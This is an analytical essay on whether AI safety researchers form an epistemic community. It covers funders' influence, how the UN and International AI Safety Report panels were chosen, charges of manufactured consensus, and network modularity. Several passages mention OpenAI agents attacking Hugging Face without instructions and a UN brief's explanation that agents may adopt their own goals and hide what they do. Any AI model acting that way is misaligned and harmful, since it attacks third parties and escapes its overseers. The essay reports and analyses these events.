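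It is much harder to show that funding changes people's views. ARENA's participants became more confident that technical safety was the right career for them, rising from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10. But that is a belief about careers, and there was no comparison group. MATS gives applicants numerical scores, so it could run a better test by asking people just above and just below the cut-off about AI risk before the fellowship and a year later. If only the fellows became more worried, the programme would be the likely cause. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

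The history of Open Philanthropy suggests that arguments about AI risk can also influence funders. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky sharply criticised Yudkowsky's institute in 2012, and the organisation did not make AI risk an official focus until 2016, after the arguments for doing so had been made. People can also leave the cause after training. In a 2024 survey by MATS, three alumni said they were working on making AI more capable.

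Anthropic would make a good test case because Coefficient's leaders have had personal and financial ties to it. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, and joined the company in 2025. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs Coefficient's governance grants, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Moskovitz was an early investor, and Justen reports that he and Tuna moved their stake, worth more than $500 million, to a separate non-profit in early 2025. If Coefficient's money makes its grantees timid, they should criticise Anthropic less than similar researchers with other funders do, and less than they did before their grants. A researcher could check this from published work, although finding similar enough researchers would be difficult.

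The case that funders influence what people study is stronger. Coefficient says that part of its job is helping to create organisations it thinks should exist. EA Funds, which pays for small new projects, says that early funding often begins with a funder who has an idea of what is needed and then looks for someone to build it. If a field grows this way, its researchers will know most about the subjects its funders noticed first.

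In a forum discussion started by guneyulasturker, one commenter complained that AI safety researchers assume a capable AI will behave like an animal with a will to survive, and so neglect other designs that might be safer. Courses and fellowships that teach the same few readings would help spread such an assumption, even if no donor held it.

Funders can reply that they also support their critics. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round had a separate track for fairness, and two of its three recommenders were Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who have warned against defining AI safety by existential risk. This gave critics some say over where the money went, but the track's recommendations came to only $1.8 million, about 5 percent of the total, and the largest was for GovAI. Researchers who avoid these donors have far less to apply for. The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons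 from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) reports that the fund gave €2.4 million in 2025 and received a record 325 proposals.

Funders can also point out that grantees have more choice than they used to. If the bulletin's estimates are right, Coefficient's share of the money from the six funders in the first table will fall from about 75 percent in 2025 to 57 percent in 2026, even though its spending will more than double. The Survival and Flourishing Fund now offers part of its money as matching pledges, which grantees can collect only if they raise money elsewhere. Most of METR's award was a matching pledge.

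The new sources are less independent than they might seem from their number. Lightcone Commons, a fund that began this year, got its first money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and an effective altruism fund. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on the value of OpenAI. EA Funds cites an estimate that fortunes made from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what American donors intend to give, with much of the early spending going towards a safe transition to advanced AI. Grantees would then depend less on Moskovitz and Tuna, but more of them would be funded by wealth from the companies whose products they study.

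## Official panels and the charge of manufactured consensus

Governments, as well as donors, influence which experts are heard. They appoint panels to review the evidence on AI, and serving on one can lead ministers and journalists to see someone as an expert. The two most prominent are the group that writes the International AI Safety Report and the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Both have warned that safeguards lag behind what AI can do. Some critics see a *manufactured consensus*, meaning apparent agreement that comes from selecting, funding or promoting people who already agree.

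### Boundary-work

Scientists argued over who belongs inside science long before AI. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn called this *boundary-work* in a 1983 paper, and found that scientists describe science differently depending on whom they want to keep out. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall told the public that science, unlike religion, was practical. To set scientists above engineers, he said science was theoretical and that scientists did not work for profit.

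In Gieryn's account, one of the three forms of boundary-work is expelling rivals by calling them amateurs or cranks. Anatomists in nineteenth-century Edinburgh did this to phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull. Meredith Whittaker did something similar to AI safety researchers when she called existential risk a ghost story. A minister who accepted that description would not appoint them to a scientific panel.

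Scientists can also move into subjects that others regard as their own. In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), mentions the brief's suggestion that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. Diplomats normally handle that subject, and no panel member's official biography mentions work on war or arms control. The panel's mandate covers only non-military AI.

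The third form is protecting autonomy, which means keeping outsiders from controlling scientists' work. Gieryn's example is a 1982 report in which the US National Academy of Sciences resisted secrecy rules for university research, arguing that little American technology reached the Soviet Union through such research. When the UN panel presented its first report in July 2026, a journalist asked why it had not recommended an international body to test models before release. According to a UN transcript, Yoshua Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the work and "pollute" the panel's ability to provide evidence. His co-chair, Maria Ressa, said that leaving out recommendations made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

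Boundary-work can be honest, and the anatomists were right to reject phrenology. Gieryn explains how people draw a boundary around science, but whether they drew it in the right place has to be checked separately.

### How Britain and the UN chose their experts

At the time of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, British ministers picked Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report, and he then chose its writers and senior advisers. Countries and international organisations nominate other experts, who review the drafts.

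The UN chose its panel's members first. In the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), governments asked the Secretary-General to hold an open call and recommend 40 people, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. The five-week call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the panel's FAQ, so about one applicant in 65 got a seat. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, António Guterres says the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates. The Assembly appointed all 40 in February 2026, and they elected Bengio and Ressa in March.

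| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chose the chair** | British ministers | The panel's members |
| **Who chose the authors** | The chair | The Secretary-General, then the General Assembly |
| **Could anyone apply?** | No | Yes |
| **What other governments do** | Nominate experts to review drafts | Nominate candidates and vote on the list |
| **Subject** | Risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |

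The UN was looking for experts on AI, and few of those it chose specialise in AI safety. Apart from Bengio, who leads LawZero, only Qinghua Lu of Australia's national science agency and Maximilian Nickel of Meta have biographies in the UN's *Panel Members* that mention work on AI safety or alignment. Other members study children's rights online, use AI to analyse space radiation, or build language models for South-East Asia.

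Ressa is a journalist and would not count as an expert under any test based on machine learning papers. She won the Nobel Peace Prize for defending press freedom in the Philippines, and told the General Assembly that she used to receive an average of 90 hate messages an hour. Her experience gives her expertise, much like that of the Cumbrian sheep farmers, but it does not help her judge whether a model is deceiving its developers.

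In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke counts four panel members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms (Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce). Nobody on the panel works for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models were behind the best-known incidents of 2026.

### Whether states should have more say

Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. These countries wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts and a loose link to guide how the panel was run. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The compromise was a vague promise that the Secretary-General would give "due consideration" to governments' nominations.

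Developing countries had good reason to ask, because governments are more likely to act on a report they helped commission, and they may know able researchers who are not famous enough abroad to do well in an open call. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives states a much bigger role. They help choose its questions, review its drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. But Oweke notes that this approval has become harder as climate change has become more political, and an IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, which is too slow for a field that changes as fast as AI.

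Another difficulty is members' ties to their governments. Ukraine abstained from the vote on the panel's members because of Russia's nominee, who it said had close links with Russian state institutions and a senior post at a leading state-owned bank, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The panel's Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank. Ukraine's complaint is reasonable, but a ban on experts with government ties would also exclude nearly every leading Chinese researcher.

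The list passed by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which voted against it with Paraguay, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reports that the Americans also complained about a lack of transparency in how the UN chose the members. The UN published its criteria, but a rejected applicant cannot learn from criteria such as "outstanding expertise" why someone else got the seat.

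Governments also failed to agree on how the panel should work, so its members have to write their own rules. After the vote, Britain's representative asked the members to publish how they would use evidence and handle disagreements.

### The UN panel and its donors

On 25 September 2026, four days after the panel's brief on Hugging Face, the journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies it was assessing.

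This admission is less damaging than it sounds, because the UN never required members to be free of conflicts. The General Assembly required them to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, both as candidates and while serving. The UN consistently answers doubts about independence by saying that members make these disclosures, serve as individuals and do not need UN approval for their findings.

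Ressa had given a longer answer in June, when the European Union asked how the panel managed members' ties to technology companies and AI laboratories. In the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), she distinguished healthy interest from interference. She said the panel's safeguards were continuing disclosures, confidentiality arrangements, and strict limits on who could attend meetings or see documents.

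These safeguards may work well, but outsiders cannot tell, because the panel's first report did not include members' individual declarations. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report named the panel's donors but not the amounts or conditions of their donations. The donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money came from eBay. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence of capture. They pointed out that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' disclosure forms in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them.

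(The critics have interests to declare as well, and did so. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and the Omidyar Network has also funded the website that published the criticism.)

Some ties between panel members and AI investors are public. Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, both helped to fund LawZero. These ties could have influenced Bengio in either direction, since a donor who still owned part of an AI company might want the panel to treat it leniently, while one who feared AI might welcome an alarming brief. The panel strongly criticized OpenAI, describing the traditional model of safeguarding as "unravelling", so there is little sign that donations made it lenient.

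The four members from technology firms raise the opposite suspicion, since their employers would probably prefer reassuring findings. If the panel published members' declarations of interest and recorded how each member judged the main risks, readers could check whether those with ties to worried donors, or to the companies, judged them differently from the other members.

Other critics object to the panel's choice of subjects. Tucker and colleagues ask why the report gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk so much more room than the harms and inequalities of existing systems, and note that these priorities match the research of some of the panel's best-known members. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticizes the panel's definition of AI, which is based on earlier ones from the OECD and the European Union but leaves out more of the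 people who design and train the systems than they do. If a report describes AI as acting by itself, losing control of it can seem a more natural worry than what its owners do with it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can point to the coverage of its *Preliminary Report*, which has findings in seven areas, including human rights, child safety and the economy. Salvaggio also quotes a passage from the report that attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. But Tucker and colleagues are right that the panel should have explained how it ranked its subjects, because a panel can treat each piece of evidence fairly and still mislead governments about which dangers deserve most attention.

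### Sacks and the charge of fearmongering

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a cruder accusation in October 2025. After Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay describing AI as something developers grow and do not fully understand, Sacks accused him of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it.

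In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) replied that Clark and Dario Amodei "aren't faking it". In Albergotti's view, the two sides disagreed about the technology. Sacks saw gradual progress in a competitive market, with AI still needing human supervision for most tasks, while Clark worried that AI might eventually learn to improve itself. Within a year Amodei reported that AI was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked another company without instructions, which Anthropic could not have arranged. Clark's worry looks better founded now than it did then.

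Sacks's theory also predicts that regulation should favour Anthropic. But according to Tucker and colleagues, the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make the company disable two of its models worldwide, and they came back 18 days later. This does not disprove the accusation, since a strategy can backfire, but Sacks would have to explain why such a sophisticated company had frightened the government into shutting down the company's own products.

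Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, thinks Anthropic's staff are sincere but objects to the company's influence. He argues that by building AI while calling itself careful, Anthropic makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build it. On this view, the company makes the problem look easier to solve than it is, whereas Sacks thinks it makes the danger look greater than it is. Anthropic could be doing both, but the two effects would push expert opinion in opposite directions.

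Even if Sacks were right about Anthropic, his accusation would not explain why people outside the company agree with Anthropic. Bengio, Hinton and the UN panel's members don't work there. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, so discounting everyone with a commercial interest in AI policy would mean discounting him too.

### The TESCREAL critique

In a 2024 article in *First Monday*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the agreement to ideology instead of business. The article appeared in the same special issue as Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues' study of AI safety. Gebru and Torres call this ideology TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these movements hope technology will transform humanity. Two exceptions are effective altruism and longtermism, which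 is mainly about doing good for people far in the future.

The argument has several steps:

1. The movements grew out of one another and share many members and donors.
2. Their ideas descend from twentieth-century eugenics, which aimed to improve the human stock. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society.
3. People in these movements expect AGI to bring either utopia or extinction, so some try to build it and others try to make it safe.
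4. Both groups therefore treat AGI as the most important subject there is, and draw money and attention away from the people whom today's AI harms.

On this account, the companies and the people who warn about them are closely related groups with a common origin. Some historical evidence supports this. DeepMind's founders met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference on the singularity that Eliezer Yudkowsky had helped to start.

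One reply is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, was a committed eugenicist, and critics of AI still use his methods to measure bias. Eugenic origins could be good evidence about a field's values, for instance if they led researchers to care less about disabled people, but they have no bearing on whether a trained model will resist shutdown.

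The label also covers people with very different goals. Some rationalists want a treaty to ban the largest training runs, while some transhumanists want AGI as soon as possible. The sociologist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, has compared the critique to a conspiracy theory and complains that it ignores the left-wing tradition in futurism. The label also fits official panels poorly, since most members of the UN panel have careers in ordinary computer science, medicine or law, and nothing in their biographies connects them to any of the seven movements.

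The critique is more accurate as a description of how alignment research began. If a newcomer learned about AI from the same few forums and fellowships as everyone else, their agreement adds little independent support to the conclusions taught there, whatever the founders believed.

Gebru and Torres also argue, separately from their historical argument, that nobody can properly test a system meant to do any task, because nobody can list everything it might do. Engineers, by contrast, can test a bridge against the loads it will carry. Gebru and Torres conclude that people should build AI for narrow, well-defined purposes. An evaluator who saw agents misbehave in unexpected ways in 2026 might well agree.

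### A test for manufactured agreement

All of these charges could be true without anyone lying. If an organiser invites only people who share a view, their agreement shows very little, even if they are all sincere. Four questions help to distinguish this kind of agreement from agreement that experts reached by examining the evidence.

- Did the members reach their view by independent routes? People from different fields and countries are less likely to have copied the same mistake.
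- Were there dissenters in the room, and can readers find out what they thought?
- Have the members disclosed their interests? A conflict doesn't make someone wrong, but readers need to know where to look for bias.
- Did the organisers choose the members before knowing their opinions?

The last question matters most. Suppose half of all qualified experts are seriously worried about losing control of AI. If organisers pick 40 of them without regard to opinion, the chance that 30 or more will be worried is only about one in 900. But if the organisers are three times as likely to pick a worried expert as an unworried one, the expected number is 30. A panel with 30 worried members would therefore be strong evidence about expert opinion if the organisers ignored opinion when choosing it, but almost no evidence if they favoured worried experts this much.

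This question is less useful in a settled field. The organisers of any competent panel on climate change could have guessed its members' opinions, because nearly all climate scientists agree. But surveys keep showing that AI experts disagree, so the choice of members for an AI panel can make a large difference.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent routes** | Partly | Mostly, until members began to write together |
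| **Dissenters** | Present, with disagreements in the text | Free to record dissent, but nobody did |
| **Disclosed interests** | Officials assessed conflicts but did not publish the result | To the UN, not individually to the public |
| **Chosen before opinions were known** | Not the chair | Probably most members, but not Bengio |

The International AI Safety Report has the best record on dissent. Critics of the industry such as Arvind Narayanan and Deborah Raji helped write its first edition, published in January 2025. That edition also recorded a disagreement that someone trying to manufacture consensus would have left out: some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

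The report is weakest on how its chair and writers were selected. Bengio had signed the pause letter and warned the US Senate months before Britain appointed him chair, so ministers knew his views when they gave him the power to choose the writers. He evidently used that power to include people who disagreed with him, but a sceptical chair might have produced a report with different priorities.

The UN panel does better on selection and on independent routes. Its members come from 37 countries, including Iran and Israel, and the United States and China. Ressa said that agreeing across national lines had been remarkably easy, and these countries have no obvious shared interest in exaggerating the dangers of AI. Most members also had no public reputation as alarmists or sceptics, so organisers would have had trouble picking them to produce a particular answer.

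However, the members split into seven working groups, choosing the ones that suited their expertise. Everyone could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings, but a scholar of children's rights who approves a passage on deceptive AI is probably trusting Bengio and a few colleagues. Forty signatures on that passage are therefore much weaker evidence than forty independent opinions. The members also had little time to learn one another's subjects, since by Ressa's account they wrote the report in about a month and a half.

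The lack of recorded dissent is harder to interpret. At an April meeting in Madrid, the panel agreed that each member could refuse to sign off on the finished report and have their disagreement stated at the end. Bengio told the Assembly that nobody used this right. But Tucker and colleagues observe that the report includes a statement that "no member endorses every point", so disagreements evidently remained. A single yes or no on a long document is a poor way to discover them, because someone who objects to three sentences will usually still sign.

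Ressa said that a group this varied settles near the centre of its members' views, so governments were receiving "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Members who wanted stronger warnings may have accepted weaker ones, but members who thought the dangers overblown may also have accepted some warnings they doubted. Ressa herself said that the members had argued over risks and opportunities. Without a record of what each side gave up, outsiders cannot tell whether the text is more or less alarming than the average member's opinion.

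The September brief presented both camps' views more fairly. The panel gave the security professionals' explanation of the Hugging Face attack, that people had neglected basic precautions, and called it the default interpretation. It also gave a more serious explanation, that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they are doing. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either. Oweke warns, though, that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

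Both panels agree that nobody can yet guarantee that the most advanced AI will follow instructions. The charge of manufactured consensus is fairly weak against this finding, mostly because the finding does not depend on the panels. A company that had such a guarantee would have strong reason to publish it. The charge is stronger against the importance the panels attach to catastrophic risk compared with the harm AI is already doing, since this reflects the members' priorities and neither panel has shown how those would change with different members. The panels are also not fully independent of each other, since Bengio leads the first and co-chairs the second.

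The UN panel could answer much of this criticism with little effort. Each member could privately write down how likely a finding is to be true and how much it matters, both before and after the panel discusses it. The panel could then publish the spread of both sets of answers, without names, so readers could see whether members already agreed or persuaded one another. The panel sets its own working methods, so it would not need any government's permission. Its next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in New York in May 2027.

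## How the criteria come out under different boundaries

Scholars who look for an epistemic community in AI, like officials choosing a panel, have to decide whom to count before they can say what the members think. At least three scholars have applied Peter Haas's concept to AI, and each counted different people.

### Three studies and whom they counted

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) counted researchers, engineers, graduate students, campaigners and some other technology workers as part of the community, mainly in American and European laboratories. Belfield credited them with several successes. In 2018, fifty researchers promised to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared it was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not develop them. The same year, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven,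 the company's work for the US Defense Department, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

Belfield concluded that this community had strong shared causal beliefs and notions of validity, as well as common policy projects. It also met most of the conditions that Cross lists for persuading governments. The issue was new and uncertain, members could reach top officials and executives, and they got involved before the terms of the debate were settled.

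But Belfield asserted the shared beliefs without measuring them. Belfield also discusses another explanation for the successes, which is that AI companies could not easily replace these workers. Google may have given up Maven because it feared losing engineers, who could threaten to leave without sharing a theory of AI.

The issue probably mattered as well. Belfield lists OpenAI, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute among the groups this community produced. People from all four could oppose killer robots together and still disagree about human extinction.

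Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, considered a much smaller group, the experts who might help to control military AI. Maas argued from the history of nuclear weapons that organised epistemic communities can help to bring about arms control. Belfield cites Maas among the sceptics who doubted that the experts on military AI were yet coherent enough to do what American experts had done for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The coherence required may be lower than it sounds, since the nuclear experts Adler studied belonged to several factions in one country and their ideas still spread to the Soviet Union.

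Kalish's thesis *Existential Risk* (2025), which covers the United States and China between 2015 and 2024, counted advocates as well as researchers as members of the AI safety community. Kalish found that the community had many of the attributes of an epistemic community but little lasting influence, and attributed its lack of influence to competition between the two countries. The US government's early interest in regulation gave way to deregulation, while the Chinese government supported AI ethics principles but put ideological conformity and national security first.

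This verdict is about influence, and a community can exist without getting what it wants. The thesis also covers only the period before 2026, when six companies promised the White House they would hire outside auditors, and the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI with China. Both followed a summer of alarming incidents, so it is hard to say how much credit the experts deserve.

| Study | Who counts | Verdict |
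|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Almost anyone who works on AI or campaigns about it, mostly in the United States and Europe | Fairly coherent, with some clear successes |
| Maas | Experts on military AI | Could help to bring about arms control if organised |
| Kalish | Researchers, scientists and advocates in the United States and China | Many of the attributes, little lasting influence |

These verdicts are compatible because they are about different people. They also come partly from people who would themselves count as governance scholars, since Belfield worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Maas was a research affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

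### Six boundaries

The next table starts with alignment researchers, wherever they work, and adds one or two groups at a time. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence about each group, not measurements. "Reach" means that members are in a position to advise several governments. Haas does not require reach, but expects a community that crosses borders to have more lasting influence than a national one.

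| People counted | Principled beliefs | Causal beliefs | Notions of validity | Policy enterprise | Recognised competence | Reach across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alignment researchers** | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Weak | Mixed | Weak |
| **+ other company staff and governance scholars** | Mixed | Mixed | Weak | Mixed | Mixed | Weak |
| **+ evaluators and domain specialists** | Mixed | Weak | Mixed | Mixed | Strong | Mixed |
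| **+ eminent deep learning scientists** | Mixed | Weak | Mixed | Mixed | Strong | Mixed |
| **+ ethics and fairness researchers** | Weak | Weak | Mixed | Weak | Strong | Mixed |
| **+ Chinese researchers** | Weak | Weak | Mixed | Weak | Strong | Strong |

Some of these ratings are much safer than others.

| Group added | Main reason for the ratings | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment researchers** | Nearly all want to prevent a catastrophe, but they disagree about a pause and about which experiments would show that a model is safe | Fairly high |
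| **Company staff and governance scholars** | Scholars can draft treaties, but they weigh evidence differently, and outsiders cannot check company data | Medium |
| **Evaluators and domain specialists** | They bring shared tests and established reputations, but many have no view on why AI might be dangerous | Medium |
| **Eminent deep learning scientists** | Governments listen to Hinton and Bengio, but LeCun rejects their fears | Medium |
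| **Ethics and fairness researchers** | Many put justice for people already harmed first, and some call talk of extinction a diversion | High on values, low on validity |
| **Chinese researchers** | Members can advise Beijing as well as Washington, but Chinese experts cannot always say what they think | Low |

Alignment researchers alone come closest to sharing values, but their standards of evidence are unsettled. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code that would require researchers to document their work, publish their research materials and disclose their red-teaming. One aim is to let outsiders check the claims of a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation.

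Recognition of their competence is uneven too. Ahmed and colleagues describe policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic turning to this community for solutions. Academics have been harder to convince. In an interview with Transformer, Naomi Saphra of Harvard compared their wariness to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. For Haas's purposes, recognition by policymakers matters more, because a community needs standing with the people it advises.

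Adding governance scholars strengthens the policy enterprise, because they can turn a worry about AI into a law or a treaty. It also weakens shared notions of validity, because these scholars learned to judge historical cases and legal texts instead of experiments. Evaluators partly make up for this with tests that people of many opinions accept.

Causal beliefs get a low rating after domain specialists join, but this depends on how the analyst treats people without an opinion. A virologist who has never thought about AI takeover neither shares nor rejects the alignment researchers' theory. If the analyst ignored such people, the rating would be mixed.

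The validity rating is the most doubtful one for ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller seem to go too far in calling the empirical standards of safety and ethics research almost entirely disjoint. Their reason is that safety researchers try to make a model fail, while ethics researchers audit how a system treats people. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found red-teaming in both literatures, and a fairness audit is also a test that someone else can repeat.

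Including Chinese researchers extends the field's international reach, though they have limited ties with American colleagues. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that China has been the largest foreign collaborator on American AI safety papers since 2017, but that most of those papers have no foreign co-author. For AI research in general, *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that work between the two countries makes up about 12.4 percent of international collaboration.

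Ideas about AI safety can spread between countries without co-authorship. For AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, a fellow of the Centre for the Governance of AI collected more than 60 mainland Chinese media sources that discussed four Western essays on AI safety. The summaries were generally credible, but they often avoided mentioning competition with the United States or the Communist Party's control. A Chinese reader could therefore learn the essays' arguments about AI's dangers but miss much of their arguments about policy.

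Contact abroad also seems to have given Chinese experts more influence at home. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), AI safety became a legitimate policy subject in China partly because leading Chinese figures attended the Bletchley summit and signed an international statement on extinction risk, though economic growth remained a higher priority.

The order in which groups join also affects the result. Here the ethics researchers join before the Chinese researchers, so the widest group has great reach but little agreement. An analyst could instead leave out the ethics researchers and add only the Chinese scientists who signed the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. That group would also have great reach and would agree much more about the danger, but mainly because the Dialogues attracted people who already took it seriously.

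### How agreement can fall while public standing rises

A wider boundary can make a community look both weaker and stronger. Suppose that 90 percent of 100 core members believe AI could escape human control, and that widening the boundary adds 300 people from other fields, 40 percent of whom believe it. The share of members who hold the belief falls from 90 to 52.5 percent, but the number who hold it rises from 90 to 210.

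Believers after the change = 90 + 120 = 210

Agreement = 210 ÷ 400 = 52.5 percent

Agreement has fallen from 90 percent to 52.5 percent, but the number of people who agree has risen from 90 to 210. An open letter could now have all 210 signatures, many of them from people with established reputations elsewhere, and ministers might well take it more seriously. Campaigners would probably quote this letter. Their opponents would probably quote a survey of the same 400 people, which would suggest that experts are almost evenly split.

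Adding a few famous newcomers changes the level of agreement only slightly. If ten eminent scientists join the original 100 and four of them share the belief, agreement falls to 94 out of 110, or about 85 percent. This is why adding Hinton, Bengio and LeCun changes none of the ratings in the table. But a minister who hears LeCun contradict Hinton may conclude that the experts are divided, whatever the other hundred think. Weighting people by fame would also give a lower figure than counting everyone equally.

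How much experts agree also depends on how the belief is worded. Field found that AI experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Yet 78 percent of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. People can agree on a modest claim like that and still be badly split over a stronger one, so a survey can usually find a consensus if its questions are mild enough.

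### Testing for one network or several

Shared beliefs are only part of Haas's definition, which also requires a network. Network scientists often use *modularity* to judge how sharply a network divides into groups. Newman and Girvan (2004), in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, define it as

Q = Σ(eᵢᵢ − aᵢ²)

Here eᵢᵢ is the share of all ties that join two members of group i. Every tie has two ends, and aᵢ is the share of those ends that belong to group i. If people chose their partners without regard to group, about aᵢ² of the ties would fall inside group i. Q is the sum of the differences eᵢᵢ − aᵢ² over all groups.

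In an invented network of 100 ties, 45 are inside a safety group, 35 are inside an ethics group and 20 are between them. Each of those 20 ties has one end in each group, so the safety group has 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55 of all the ends and the ethics group has 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45.

Q = (0.45 − 0.55²) + (0.35 − 0.45²) = 0.1475 + 0.1475 = 0.295

A score of zero would mean that the groups make no difference to who works with whom. The invented network scores just below the range of about 0.3 to 0.7 that Newman and Girvan say is usual for networks with strong divisions, but many of those networks have more than two groups, which raises the highest possible score. *Comparing community structure identification* explains that two equal groups with no ties between them would score only 0.5. The invented network therefore has about three-fifths of the highest score possible for two groups, and is closer to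 two separate networks than to a single undivided one.

Roytburg and Miller's data on conference authors give a similar result. Their homophily figures imply that about 47 percent of ties were within safety, 36 percent within ethics and 17 percent between the two, so Q is about 0.33. The true division is probably weaker because of how the study labelled the authors in its sample.

Random networks can also get a respectable score by chance. *Comparing community structure identification* gives the example of a random network with 128 points and 1,024 ties, which can reach 0.208 if someone searches for the highest-scoring way to divide it. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* reports the same effect in other random networks. Researchers who use a computer to find the groups should therefore compare their result with random networks of the same size. The problem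 is smaller when the groups are based on something other than the ties, such as people's job titles.

Modularity does not measure what researchers believe. If every safety researcher in the invented network decided that AI was harmless, Q would still be 0.295. A low score is not evidence of agreement, because people write papers with colleagues they disagree with. Two groups in different countries can also reach the same view without working together, so a high score does not show disagreement.

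The score also depends on what counts as a tie. The same people could form two networks on a map of co-authorship but one on a map of shared funders.

### Choosing members by their beliefs

In the invented group of 400, an analyst who counts only the believers as experts gets a community of 210 people in perfect agreement. That agreement comes from leaving out the other 190, so it is not evidence of what experts think. This circularity problem is easy to fall into because Haas defines a community by what its members share.

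Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, makes membership depend mainly on shared concerns about AI, and compares the community to play-doh because "it takes the shape of whoever held it last". Frazier then treats the range of countries and professions among the members as a reason to take their warnings seriously. But some people in every profession worry about AI, so a community open to anyone with serious worries is likely to include lawyers, biologists and journalists. Their variety would be better evidence if Frazier had picked the professions first and then found that most people in them were worried.

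*The Epistemic Community Approach to European and East Asian Economic and Monetary Integration* (2000) found the same weakness in the wider literature. Scholars seldom justified their choice of members, so they could always find some community whose beliefs matched the policy that governments adopted. The article proposes establishing from evidence which characteristics the members share, and using these to justify who counts. Other researchers could then show that a supposed community did not exist or had made no difference.

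For AI, this would mean choosing people by job, research topic or publications and only then asking what they believe. But some circularity would remain, because hiring and funding already favour people who worry about AI. A list of AI safety employees is therefore partly selected for that worry, even if the analyst ignored opinions when compiling it.

Choosing people by one belief and then asking about their others is also useful. McLean's interviewees all took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, so we learn nothing from their agreement about that. We learn more from their disagreement over whether to campaign for a pause, which shows that people who fear a catastrophe can still favor different policies.

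### Three ways to describe the field

An analyst could describe all these people as one epistemic community, as several that cooperate, or as a core with a looser periphery.

The case for one community rests on the nuclear experts Adler studied, whose factions counted as a single community because they had common ground against their rivals. Alignment researchers, governance institute staff and worried company employees could qualify in the same way. Many share funders and training, nearly all want to prevent a catastrophe, and they have common opponents, such as David Sacks, who call their warnings fearmongering. The description fits less well if it includes ethics researchers who think the warnings are a distraction, because the community then contains some of its own rivals.

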